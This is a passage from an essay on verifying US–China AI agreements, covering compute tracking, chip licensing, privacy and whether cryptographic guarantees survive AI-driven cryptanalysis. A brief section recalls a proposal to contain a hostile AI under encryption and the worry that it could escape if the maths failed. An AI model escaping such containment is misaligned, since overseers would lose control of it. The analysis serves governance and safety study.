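Secret projects also need staff, who might report them. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors. If a secret project had that many people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would fall to 18%. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, but warn that AI may allow projects to run with fewer people. Intelligence agencies can also search without the host's cooperation, and they have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear violations.

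The auditor-in-a-box has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It can show that a company honestly answered a question about the data it put into the box, but it can't rule out that the company is using other data elsewhere. Its developers therefore want repeated visits from a human auditor with wide access.

Some doubt about compliance will remain, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections mattered. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

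### What the proposals assume

| Proposal | Main assumptions | Time needed | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* | Rival governments and their companies collude but fear exposure, and guards can protect the site | Weeks or months, as a target | Individual uses of a model, including an approved model put to a banned use |
| Baker and colleagues | The rules cover projects that use thousands of chips for months | Soon for methods that rely on staff, but only after much more research for most others | Large undeclared projects and hidden data centres |
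| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Developers can train across many small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, and the rules may cover secret military work | Perhaps several months for devices outside the AI chip, several years for new chip features | Breaches of rules on data-centre computing, but little about AI in weapons |

Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed each layer to work without the others, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. The layers that rely on staff could start first, although nobody knows how reliable those layers would be.

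The Oxford report makes more pessimistic assumptions about training. If developers can train a powerful model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, inspectors who look only at large clusters will miss the training. But inspecting small sites would affect many more companies and people.

The report describes two ways to produce trustworthy records. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, which the report considers quicker, and the other uses new network equipment. The attacks of 2025 weaken the case for using existing chips, at least between rival governments, and make the network equipment seem safer. Baker and colleagues had already expected that hackers could defeat the chips then on sale.

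The proposals also differ on where to examine the host's secrets. The Oxford report favours a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. MIRI's isolated rooms keep the data inside the host's buildings, but someone then has to guard a room in each one. The Oxford report judges that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. The MIRI draft's timeline of weeks or months is a requirement its author set for the design, and the Oxford estimate is more believable because so many parts are untested.

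### Could inspectors do without cryptography?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI development. It would limit the scale of training, and inspectors would verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

The case for physical inspection is strongest for a complete shutdown, because a data centre that is switched off has no running computation to keep secret. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the doors and read the electricity meter without hashes or proofs. They would rely on what they could see, like the two AIs that watch a joint machine being built, so advances in codebreaking would not undermine their checks.

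The proposal by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to today's safe AI applications, so many chips would stay on and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. Inspectors could do this by reading everything, but few companies and no army would agree to that. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because the access that lets a rival confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Better AI makes this problem worse because it helps inspectors infer more from whatever they collect.

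Inspectors can search for hidden machines, a task for which cryptography is of little use. For machines that keep running, hashes and proofs let a rival check the work without reading all of it.

### Who holds the off switch?

Baker and colleagues also consider chips that would block work that breaks the rules. In one version, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Chips in hidden data centres would soon become useless, but whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's AI.

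The cypherpunks fought a related plan, the Clipper chip, which the American government proposed in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but leave copies of the keys with government agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. The cypherpunks objected that everyone who used the chip would have to trust the government with their calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way around the key-copying system. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

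Licensed AI chips would sit mainly in large data centres rather than homes, but they would also give great power to whoever held the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale users and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If three of five governments had to approve a shutdown, no single government could order one, but any three could still act against the other two. In another version, the host issues its own licences and the checker can only see them. The checker would get much of the same information, but no foreign government would have an off switch.

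MIRI's network taps create a privacy problem, even though they don't switch anything off. The host has to keep its traffic, including users' conversations, or be able to reproduce it, so that inspectors can examine old records with newer software. The hashes hide these conversations from the foreign checker but not from the host's own government. Chaum's warning about a "dossier society" applies, especially if the agreement bans particular uses of AI, because someone then has to examine what people use it for.

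### Where governments and AI companies stand

The American and Chinese governments began to discuss AI more formally in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington had not issued a matching statement when the article appeared. AI was also on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

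In November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and the rule would be hard to check. The Oxford report rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

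In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published the same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies. They divide the possible methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some are more mature than others.

On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article comes from Amodo, an engineering firm that works on network taps and so has a stake in the subject. The companies' practical work is on a smaller scale. For example, Anthropic has taken part in a British government pilot that used trusted hardware to run confidential safety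 tests.

This work had little funding until recently. Baker and colleagues mentioned $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of verification devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025.

Better devices won't help if one side doesn't want a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any agreement on pace that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. Daley sees a similar problem on the other side, since a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to let a rival monitor it.

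Daley therefore examines a weaker bargain, in which both countries continue to develop AI but declare their largest training runs in advance. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. Such a deal is most plausible when neither country is confident that a lead would last.

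## Do cryptographic guarantees hold against AI that does cryptanalysis?

If governments use hashes and signatures to secure an AI agreement, those tools will have to withstand attacks by AIs as capable as the ones the agreement covers. People who worried about AI liked cryptography partly because they believed that no intelligence, however great, could break a sound cipher. Szabo used this belief in his argument with Dai, but said it held only if one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

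### Doubts in 2010

Some LessWrong readers questioned this belief when Christiano proposed running a hostile AI under encryption. One pointed out that cryptographers had broken every earlier scheme or expected to break it eventually. The reader warned that if people were wrong about lattices, the regular grids of points on which Christiano's encryption depended, they might find out only after the AI had escaped. Others replied that some schemes probably can't be broken because the problems behind them are hard. They thought most successful attacks exploit the system around the cipher, and that system would be very simple in Christiano's design.

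Secure homomorphic encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. So it is a mistake to be more confident in the encryption than in P ≠ NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, one commenter put the chance that such encryption exists at about 75%. P ≠ NP alone doesn't guarantee secure encryption because it implies only that some cases of a problem are hard, whereas a cipher is useful only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

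### AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers often take the failure of many capable people to solve a problem as a reason to believe it is hard. In November 2026, the complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch published a two-year-old note in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* because later events had made it outdated. The note gives this reason for several such beliefs and concedes that it is not mathematical evidence.

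One of these beliefs was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes about 2*ⁿ* steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so better methods could shrink the exponent, but not below *cn*.

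In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm and a computer-checked proof. This also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic later released its own paper on the result, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs meant to be simple.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of

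*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*),

multiplied in the exponent by a constant that the formula leaves out. Suppose that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables, log *n* is 16, and both its logarithm and its square root are 4. The exponent is then simply *n*, no better than trying every combination. It falls to half of *n* only when there are 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

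Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predict that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for many other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Whether P equals NP remains an open question.

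### What a faster algorithm does to a cipher

The refutation describes what happens as puzzles grow without limit, but a cipher's key has a fixed length. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. An attacker could rewrite the search as a 3-SAT puzzle, but this would add variables for the encryption's intermediate steps. With 10,000 variables and the same assumption about the constant, the new algorithm would take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

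A less famous discovery could do much more damage. If someone found a way to find a 128-bit key in 2⁶⁴ attempts, the same computer would finish in about seven months. Users could restore their protection by doubling the length of their keys, as long as the attacker's work still doubled with every two bits added. But if the work grew only as the cube of the key length, doubling the key would make the attack take only eight times as long. Dai's claim that cryptography alone favours the defender therefore holds only while attackers have no method whose work grows this slowly with key length.

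In 2022 Fortnow argued that AI was bringing most of the benefits people would get if P equalled NP, without the loss of cryptography. By December 2026, it seemed less certain that cryptography would remain secure.

### The findings of December 2026

In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

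Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had independently led researchers at each company to flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online. These flaws are mathematical, so users have to change algorithms rather than just correct the code. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

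The companies didn't name the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the algorithms the NSA listed that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many signatures and web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA still allows RSA and a larger curve for some purposes, but its earlier guidance already specified both, so their presence reveals little about a new attack.

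VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The American government asked them to pause this work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances for researchers and seeing their findings first.

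Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She wants larger safety margins and systems that can change as attacks improve. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Confidence in a cipher comes from failed attempts to break it, and AI can make many more attempts than people.

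Separate AI-assisted findings about lattice cryptography, which Anthropic published on 30 November, illustrate her point. They include a quantum attack on some structured lattices, whose regular patterns allow smaller keys and faster calculations. Goldwasser judges that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. It doesn't improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes, or weaken schemes that use unstructured lattices.

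Valsorda found the result mildly reassuring because it suggested the companies had examined the new standards and found nothing worse. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also saw no immediate threat, though he thought dismissing the result would be risky. If such research becomes secret, outsiders will no longer know whether a scheme has survived AI's attempts to break it or someone has broken it and kept quiet.

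### What each tool depends on

A one-time pad keeps a message secret however intelligent the attacker is. The sender combines each letter of the message with a random letter from a secret key, which is as long as the message and never used again. If the encrypted message is QXB, one key turns it into YES and another turns it into WAR, and every key is equally likely. The attacker learns nothing except the message's length, even with unlimited computing power. But the two sides must safely exchange the whole key beforehand.

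The pad is useless as a commitment for the same reason. If Alice publishes QXB, she can later reveal whichever key decrypts it to the word she prefers. Verification therefore needs other tools, and most of them depend on hardness assumptions.

| What the guarantee needs | Tools | What better codebreaking could do |
|---|---|---|
| No hardness assumption | One-time pads, secret sharing if few enough parties collude, the soundness of basic interactive proofs | Nothing |
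| A function with no exploitable shortcut | Hash commitments, Merkle trees, ordinary secret-key ciphers, some signatures and short proofs | Break one function, which users can replace with another |
| A particular algebraic problem that is hard | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, lattice encryption, fully homomorphic encryption | Break every system that depends on the problem |

Hash functions are not proven safe either, and researchers have broken the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. But a hash function only has to scramble its input, so designers can avoid neat mathematical structure. Public-key encryption needs a hidden relationship between the public and private keys, which gives attackers something to study.

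The main post-quantum standards depend on structured lattices, so they replace one algebraic problem with another. NIST has also approved a signature scheme that needs only hash functions, though its signatures are much longer. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from hash functions alone.

The interactive proofs of the 1980s, such as Goldwasser's example with squares, are sound however capable the prover is, but the proofs that developers might use to verify AI training are sound only against provers with limited computing ability. Cryptographers call these weaker proofs "arguments". To keep a proof about billions of calculations short, a developer commits to the values and reveals only a few. A prover that could find two sets of values with the same commitment could therefore prove something false. This makes arguments less attractive than the earlier proofs for checking a superintelligence.

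### Most failures are in code and hardware

Attackers usually don't need to break the mathematics. Soviet officials encrypted messages with one-time pads in the 1940s, but the manufacturer had duplicated some of the pages, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

AI can search ordinary software for flaws, just as it can search mathematics for weaknesses. Finding these existing flaws gives defenders a chance to act, but people still have to make and install the repairs.

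A verification system that runs on millions of lines of ordinary code will contain such flaws, whatever cipher it uses. This favours simple devices, like MIRI's network taps, over commercial chips that run complicated security software and researchers have already defeated with physical attacks. AI can also help write software that has a proof of correctness, though such proofs have the same limits as seL4's.

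### Promises and records that must last for decades

An arms-control record may have to stay secret for decades. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information, hoping to decrypt it later. Suppose a developer deposits an encrypted copy of its model's weights in a treaty archive in 2027, and an inspector's government copies the file. If someone breaks the encryption in 2040, the developer can't protect the copied file by switching to a better cipher.

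Depositing a hash is much safer. A 256-bit hash can reveal at most 256 bits about a terabyte of weights, even to someone who can break any cipher. But the developer might eventually find different weights with the same hash and pretend they were the originals.

The parties can prevent this if they act in time. Suppose the developer publishes a second hash of the same weights in 2035, using a newer function. When inspectors ask to see the weights in 2047, the developer must produce weights that match both hashes. If nobody could find a substitute that matched the first hash in 2035, the weights behind the second hash must be the originals. The parties can renew the protection against substitution, but they can't make a leaked secret private again. For long-lived records, it therefore makes sense to use commitments that hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power,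 as Blum's coin flip hid Alice's number.

Once someone can forge a signature, they can backdate the forgery, so a genuine document signed in 2027 is convincing only if other evidence shows that it existed before the signature scheme failed. The parties could create that evidence by adding the document's hash to a public record before then.

All this requires systems that can change algorithms. Hurst wants operators to be able to do so repeatedly without an outage, and Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes this ability as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. Someone must also make the change. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four Bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer address formats within hours of the NSA's warning. Owners who had died or lost their keys could not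 do the same. An AI that had been switched off while it waited for a payment couldn't either, so the trustees of its escrow would have to make the change for it.

Rival governments must also know when to change cryptographic schemes. If the NSA sees what American companies find before anyone else does, the United States could learn that a treaty's signatures were forgeable long before China did. China would therefore have reason to insist on hashes and tools that need no hardness assumption, or to refuse to rely on the records at all.
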